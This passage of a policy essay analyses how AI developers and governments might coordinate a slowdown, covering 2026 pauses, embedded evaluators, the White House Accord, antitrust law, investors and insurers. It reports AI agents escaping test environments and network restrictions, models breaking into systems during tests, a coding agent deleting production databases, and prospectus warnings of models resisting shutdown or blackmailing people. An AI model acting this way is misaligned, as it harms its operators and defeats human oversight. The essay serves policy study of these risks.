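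AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The talks that led to SALT I took 30 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would drop to about 6% of its original level in 30 months, and a compute limit that negotiators chose on the first day would be about 16 times too loose by the day they signed.

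The last difference is that nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because of what governments might do with them, while an AI system could also escape its developer's control. Each superpower could deter the other from using nuclear weapons by threatening to retaliate. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Threats of retaliation might also deter the United States and China from misusing AI, but they would not protect either country from its own models if those models escaped control.

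This difference could also help, because a government that feared its own technology would have a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. He could do so partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones to deter an attack. American leaders have no such substitute for advanced AI, which many of them regard as essential to the country's security.

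## Agreements among the developers themselves

Frontier developers have no substitute for advanced AI, since it is what they sell. A company that stops training while its rivals continue loses customers and staff to them, yet removes only its own part of the danger. Suppose five developers each run an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined chance is about 18.5%. If one of them stops, it falls to 15.1%, and that company alone bears the losses from stopping. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even conclude that stopping would increase the danger.

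A company that would rather stop along with the others than race ahead of them is in a trust dilemma, not the gloomier prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It lacks assurance that the others will stop.

### Promises with a condition

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to hold back only if the others do, so it does not risk holding back alone. If such promises were binding, they would work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because either everyone would hold back or everyone would race, and every player prefers the first.

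According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, one market-leading developer has made a promise of this kind. The company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but an expectation is weaker than an obligation. Two developers could also each wait forever for the other to stop first, so such promises would need a common starting date or an outside trigger to work.

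In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that any developer whose model failed pause some of its work. The others would learn of the failure and pause related work too. They would then study the capability and add safeguards, and would resume only once their models met agreed safety thresholds. Developers would not have to guess who will stop first, but one that reported a failed test would halt its own work as well as everyone else's, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly.

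### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

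The old pledge had no condition about rivals, and Anthropic abandoned it when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. The new condition depends on how far behind rivals are, not on whether they also hold back. If every company had this policy, they would all keep going in a close race because none would have a significant lead, even though that is when joint restraint would help most.

Yet within months OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing work without any agreement.

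| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the growing abilities of its next model |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, announced 31 August | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
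| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date, announced by 25 September | An agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported 28 September | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its permitted scope |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, announced 30 November | A wish to improve the model's security and alignment |

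OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the September pauses. The Associated Press instead linked the broad pause to OpenAI agents probing American government websites over the summer. Amodei announced the November delay in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

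The companies lost time by pausing, so the pauses are stronger evidence of concern than warnings are. But each company had reasons to pause that did not depend on its rivals. An agent that escapes its test environment may attack the developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents did, and the escape can lead to lawsuits and official investigations. Most of the pauses were also limited to particular kinds of work or lasted only weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month lead over China that Finke estimated.

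Anthropic's delay fits even the weaker February policy, because the company may have felt it was far enough ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the race in September. It is unclear whether either company would stop for long while a close rival kept training.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the rivals slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for doing so now. The first is that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his personal forecast,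 and others saw the attack as an engineering failure.

He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, developers would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

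The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team could then check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

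Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists possible limits on training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For instance, a model that reached a certain skill at breaking into software would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further.

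Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order.

A company can take only the first step alone, and that step does not slow it down. Embedded evaluators could help with pacing by showing rivals that a promise to slow down is real, but someone still has to make the promise.

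By November Amodei was emphasizing legislation more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The law would also limit how fast AI can develop AI, so that people stay involved, and would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole.

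### Who agreed to what

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to have evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but outlined no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping models from the public would not have prevented the July attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight.

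Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed a version of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not back it. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Trump also refused, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

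By early December, developers had made real progress only on the first step. No group had announced a joint limit on the pace of development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

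| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
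| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

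Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Apollo can similarly explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's agreements are useful but fall short of what Altman promised. They are brief, give evaluators no access to the company's internal messages, and do not cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presents them as a first phase that meets its commitments under a later White House accord, and it could still widen them. OpenAI and METR both intend METR's second assignment to be broader, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

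Employees may also be nervous about answering evaluators' questions. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, remaining employees might now hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

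Financial ties also complicate evaluators' independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such ties.

Tests have limits even when the evaluator is fully independent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. Evaluators can more reliably check what a company did, such as whether it kept a training run on hold. For a pacing agreement, they would also have to report their findings quickly, because a careful study published after four months would leave rivals with much of the detection lag that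 Fudenberg and Koh warn about.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

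Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It would monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the monitoring. A committee of independent board members would oversee everything and receive the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

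Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its auditor and decide how thorough the audit is. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could comply in full and still race its rivals.

The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

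Developers had also made voluntary promises to earlier administrations and at earlier summits. In a July 2024 fact sheet, the Biden White House announced an additional commitment, and more than 16 developers pledged to follow safety plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Anthropic welcomed those pledges but said governments needed to enforce the plans' transparency.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that the current version specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed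 tests for warning signs. Either way, Anthropic could follow the policy in force because it had already changed the disputed part.

Other voluntary cooperation has gone better. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Each had relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic reported some worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A skilled rival examined each company's models critically, and neither company had to delay a product. These few cases suggest that developers keep promises more readily when doing so requires little sacrifice, so they may be less likely to keep an agreement to slow down together.

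### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American competition law may forbid the agreement that the developers most need. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. They judge most other cooperation by the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms.

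Good motives may not protect an agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected public safety. Holland & Knight warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court sees as a bare limit on output. These principles suggest roughly the following order for AI agreements, from least to most risky.

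| What developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company admits evaluators or pauses by its own decision | No agreement with a competitor, so little risk |
| All companies obey a limit that the law imposes | The law sets the limit, so little risk if they add no deal of their own |
| Companies fund safety research together and set their own timetables | Rule of reason |
| Companies share details of incidents and security flaws | Probably rule of reason, but riskier if they also share product plans |
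| Companies adopt common safety checkpoints | Uncertain, since a checkpoint may delay products |
| Companies agree to cap training compute or postpone models | May count as a limit on output, illegal per se |

Conditional commitments fit awkwardly with competition law. To reassure anyone, a commitment has to name the rivals and the work they must stop, but that precision makes it look more like an invitation to restrict output. Developers could not safely turn it into a contract either, because courts do not enforce agreements that break competition law.

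Existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and reduces the damages that participants risk, but a joint promise to do less research is not joint research. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests new safe harbours, possibly modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance to protect safety research conducted in good faith.

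Antitrust guidance would help with research and information sharing. It would do less for a joint slowdown, since it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Amodei's essay mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. A waiver strong enough to protect a slowdown would probably need an act of Congress, which would have to explicitly cover limits on development while still forbidding deals on prices, customers and wages. To prevent abuse, a public body could approve each limit and let it expire unless the danger still justified it.

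An exemption would make a slowdown legal but give no one a reason to join. A statutory limit would bind even unwilling companies and require no agreement between competitors, which may explain Amodei's move towards legislation. He had already called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method in his first essay, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

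### The objection that incumbents want the rules

The American Conservative accepts that Amodei may mean well but argues that his proposals would create a cartel, because only established companies can afford heavy regulation. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Smaller developers had already complained in August that the government was working out its rules privately with the large ones (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

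Critics also distrust the outside evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. This connection does not show that METR has softened any finding, and its report on Hugging Face exposed faults that other developers share. But a rival or a foreign government could reasonably want an evaluator without such ties.

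When the technology investor David Sacks compared Amodei's proposals to a licensing office for drivers, Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California did by limiting SB 53's heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

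Whether a rule protects the leading developers depends on its form. A fixed cost of entry protects them, but a common ceiling on capability would erase their lead, as it would a leading country's. A limit on the rate of improvement is closer to what the critics fear, because everyone would have to advance at the same speed and whoever is ahead would stay ahead. Amodei's proposal includes such limits, so the critics' objection has some force against it even if his concern is sincere.

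The danger can be real even if leading developers profit from a limit. Those that profit are more likely to comply, but they are also likely to defend the limit after the danger has passed, which is another reason to have someone else decide when it ends.

### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment is more likely to hold if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. They cannot do so with a commitment to "pace the frontier". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Outsiders can verify a promise not to start a particular training run before a given date, provided that someone outside the company has the access to check and can publish a breach without its permission. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to this kind of oversight, but Anthropic has not set a lasting limit on its pace that METR could check.

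The company must also be unable to rewrite the promise as soon as it becomes a burden. Anthropic changed its pause pledge by publishing a new version of its policy. A pledge that took six months' notice to change would at least give rivals time to respond. The penalty for breaking the promise must also be large enough to matter. SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but that is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of them and far less for the leaders.

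Finally, the promise has to bind enough competitors to make restraint worthwhile, and take effect for all of them at once. Fortune reported that the employees who petitioned in July for a slowdown asked for the same thing, along with a way to verify it. No developer's public commitment had all of these features by early December 2026. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor by the Accord's first deadline, 31 December.

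## What investors and insurers gain or lose from rules

Frontier developers fund their race with investors' money, so investors could in principle make restraint a condition of funding. Whether they would want to do so depends on what else they own.

### What common rules could save

A common limit on spending could raise investors' profits by restraining a spending race. Suppose two developers compete for a market that brings in 100 a year whoever serves it. If each spends 40 on new models, they split the market and keep 10 each. If a rule capped spending at 20, they would still split the market but keep 30 each. Neither could safely cut its spending alone, because it could lose customers to the other. Investors gain this way only if the extra spending mostly moves customers from one developer to the other. If better models also enlarge the market, a cap costs shareholders some of that growth.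 Critics also suspect a cartel when joint restraint raises profits.

Since late 2025, Anthropic has signed contracts to rent at least $417 billion worth of computing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. At its early 2026 sales rate, it would need almost 13 years to bring in that much revenue. It cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut its own prices fivefold in July.

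Rules can also make liability more predictable. If a law says which tests a developer must run, courts can apply that standard and insurers can use it to set premiums. Without such a law, a jury decides after an accident what a careful developer would have done.

Shareholders in a careful company also need protection from careless rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Common rules would make such an incident less likely, and might reassure customers if one happened.

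An investor who owns a slice of the whole economy has more to lose from a race between AI developers than one who owns only AI companies. Suppose a fund keeps 20% of its money in AI companies. Racing raises the value of those companies by 20%, but adds a 10% chance of an accident that halves the value of every company. For each 100 invested, the fund expects to end up with 98.8 if developers race and 100 if they hold back. An investor who owns only AI companies expects to end up with 114 if they race.

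In this example, the fund also prefers the race once AI companies make up more than about 26% of its holdings. Ordinary index funds may be moving toward that share. AI shares produced nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A diversified owner gains less from a spending cap than a developer's shareholders do, because it also owns the companies that sell the chips.

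### What rules could cost

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. A developer that delayed its next model while its rivals did not could lose many customers to a rival with a newer one. If every developer delayed, customers would have no newer model to switch to, so each company should lose much less revenue. Anthropic likewise warns in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without "similar constraints".

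Share prices on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, suggest that investors expected chip and equipment makers to lose most. The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 6% and the equipment maker Lam Research fell 8%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Meta and Amazon, which buy the chips, fell a little over 1.4%, less than the Nasdaq 100 index. This is consistent with a spending cap, which would reduce suppliers' sales and let their customers keep some of the money.

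But investors had also just learned that OpenAI had ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, and borrowing costs were at multi-year highs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth, and analysts pointed out that companies could still sell current models during a pause in training.

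| Group | Main gain from common rules | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified owners | Smaller losses across the economy | Lower returns on AI shares |
| Shareholders in one developer | Less spending to keep up, and protection from a rival's accident | Delayed products |
| Venture funds | More time for start-ups to build on existing models | Compliance costs, and fewer chances of an enormous win |
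| Lenders | Fewer accidents that bankrupt a borrower | Borrowers with less revenue to repay them |
| Insurers | Clearer standards for pricing risk | More claims against clients that break the new rules |

Venture funds are the most likely to oppose broad rules, because they rely on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, and a fixed compliance cost hurts small companies most. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would affect these funds less, except those that had invested in one of those developers.

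Lenders receive fixed payments however well a developer does, so they have little to gain if it wins a race. They could still lose from a slowdown. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, noted in the Straits Times article that "leases, debt and power commitments remain" if demand for computing grows more slowly. Lenders would have time to adjust to a limit announced years ahead, but not to a sudden pause after an accident.

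Some companies hold several of these positions at once. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computers and resells its models. Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought shares in Anthropic's private placement in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A company that both invests in a developer and supplies it may prefer a race, even one that wastes the developer's money, as long as the developer spends enough of that money on the supplier's products.

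### Warnings in a prospectus

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the risk that its models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep running. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly publish such long lists. A company lists risks partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that it will act on them.

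Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic, in a September draft of the filing, called the returns on its safety spending unclear and did not say how much it spent in total. The company had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company first offered them at $70 to $78, raised the price to $83, and collected $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The shares closed 17.1% higher on their first day, 19 November. In the weeks before, investors had worried about the industry's debts and about a Democratic crackdown on AI after the midterm elections,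 treating regulation mainly as a threat to their money.

Investors can't profit from correctly predicting extinction. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A high share price is therefore weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is.

Outside shareholders could not demand a slowdown either. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) criticises this arrangement for leaving the public without a voice. But the same share lets the founders ignore investors who want more speed. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. So selling shares to the public did not prevent a short pause,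 though Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace development for long by itself.

### Shareholder votes

In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, backed the push (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The investors' stake in Alphabet is far smaller than the $1.15 trillion they manage in total. Alphabet's two founders also hold just over half of its votes.

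Walmart's investors rejected a request that month for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being (ARY News, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Shopify's shareholders voted down a proposal for a responsible AI policy, which the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026). Neither company is a frontier developer, and neither proposal concerned loss of control.

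Few shareholder proposals on any subject succeed. Average support rose to 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*), but only about 7% of the proposals that reached a vote won a majority, down from 14% in 2025 (EIN Presswire, 2026, *The 2026 Proxy Season*). Shareholders also submitted fewer proposals, about 789 compared with 951. A proposal on AI can do better than average and still fail, as in 2024, when a request for a report on Apple's use of AI won 37.5% of the vote.

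No public evidence shows that a shareholder vote or a large fund's statement changed how a frontier developer trained or released a model in 2025 or 2026, though private pressure is harder to trace. Developers did pause work during 2026, but they cited incidents and test results.

### Why insurers are backing away

Insurers have acted faster than shareholders, mostly by refusing cover. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for much of the American market issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One form excludes claims for injury and property damage as well as advertising, according to The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to allow AI exclusions in corporate liability policies. Berkley's exclusion would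 apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

Insurers can handle one large loss better than thousands of smaller ones at the same moment. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million. If the claims would all come from the failure of one AI model that every customer uses, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but described a failure in a widely used model as a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

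Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies are also usually written with break-ins in mind. In April 2026 an AI coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Nobody had broken in, so a standard cyber policy might pay nothing. The incident was a small-scale loss of control over an AI system, and it falls in a gap between insurance policies.

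Insurers might still influence developers, much as fire insurers once encouraged factories to install sprinklers. To do so, they would have to offer cover with conditions attached, which a blanket exclusion does not do. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it benefits when insurers offer it.

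The largest developers may not need an insurer for ordinary claims. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. But the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than Anthropic's reserves could cover. A company that can't pay for the worst accident has too little financial reason to prevent it. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power in 1957 by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and capping their liability. A similar law for AI would give insurers a market with known limits, but the cap would also weaken developers' reason to be careful.

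### Public letters and campaign money

On 13 July 2026, four economists published a letter asking policymakers for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards benefiting humanity. More than 200 others signed it, over half of them economists, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*. They included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the venture investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm backed OpenAI early. The letter gave large-scale job losses as its example of a risk. It shows that some prominent investors will accept regulation in general, but the signatories may disagree about any particular limit.

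Investors have put more money behind opponents of strict AI rules than behind supporters. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were leading backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI safeguards. Opponents of strict rules were therefore ahead by at least five to one in these early commitments, which were not the final totals for the 2026 elections.

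### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how producers can come to support limits on their own product. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, questioned the science for years. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then stopped around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs.

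British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and a lawsuit around that time threatened to force new rules on American producers alone. In 1986 DuPont and an American industry group came out in favour of international limits, which would bind their European competitors too. DuPont also said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

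A ban could then be attractive, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a company earns 5 cents on a kilogram of CFC that sells for $1, and 60 cents on a kilogram of a substitute that sells for $3. No customer will buy the substitute while the CFC is legal. If a treaty removes CFCs from every market, the company gives up 5 cents a kilogram and gains 60.

The Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In March 1988, soon after a scientific panel confirmed the damage to the ozone layer, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later agreed on a full phase-out. Substitutes helped to bring about regulation, but they were not yet on sale when countries signed in 1987, so the prospect of regulation also helped to create them. DuPont could also afford to change, since CFCs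 brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

### Inspections that chemical firms helped to design

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, required chemical companies to give up almost nothing they sold. The companies objected to inspections because inspectors might take valuable recipes. But industry groups in America, Europe and elsewhere advised the negotiators and helped run trial inspections at working plants instead of fighting the treaty.

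The resulting rules deal with part of the trade-off between transparency and security. When one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspected plant may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so an inspector can learn that a tank holds no nerve agent without finding out what is in it.

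The American chemical industry then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, warning that companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate agreed in April 1997, days before the treaty took effect. The convention now has 193 members, and its inspectors may visit any of them, according to Wasil and colleagues. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, however, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

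Companies could accept the rules easily in both cases because they kept a profitable business. But when governments tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, worries about company secrets gave companies a reason to object. Industry support therefore seems to depend on what a treaty leaves companies to sell and how well it protects their secrets.

### What could replace a more powerful model

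AI developers have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, and a less capable model does not do the same job as a more capable one.

Existing models are the nearest thing AI developers now have to a substitute product. A limit on training would leave these models on sale, and data centres could earn money by running them, which would help lenders and cloud companies. It would help developers less. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best paid ones by only about four months. If a freeze stopped the leading models from improving while the free ones caught up, customers could get much the same service for little more than the cost of the computing. DuPont, by contrast, expected to charge more for its substitutes than for the product it gave up.

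Specialised systems, such as models that only design proteins, might be easier to control, but they could do only some of what customers pay general-purpose models to do.

A developer that owned a proven method of keeping powerful AI under control would gain from a law requiring its use, much as a chemical company with a patented refrigerant gained from the end of CFCs. The public would be safest if every developer used the method, but the owner would profit most by withholding it. A government could require the owner to license it at a fixed price.

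No method yet exists for proving that developers can control a stronger model. Governments might not have to wait for one before acting, since DuPont resumed its research on CFC substitutes once it expected regulation. A law that required proof of control before anyone trained a stronger model, starting on a known date, would give developers a commercial reason to devote more than 6% of their research computing to safety. The comparison with DuPont is limited, however, because its chemists already knew which compounds to try.

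## Pressure from employees, campaigners and voters

Investors and insurers had little visible effect on the pace of AI development in 2026. Employees, campaigners and voters pressed for restraint more openly, through letters, resignations and ballots. Whether this pressure helps rival governments agree depends on which deals each could get accepted at home.

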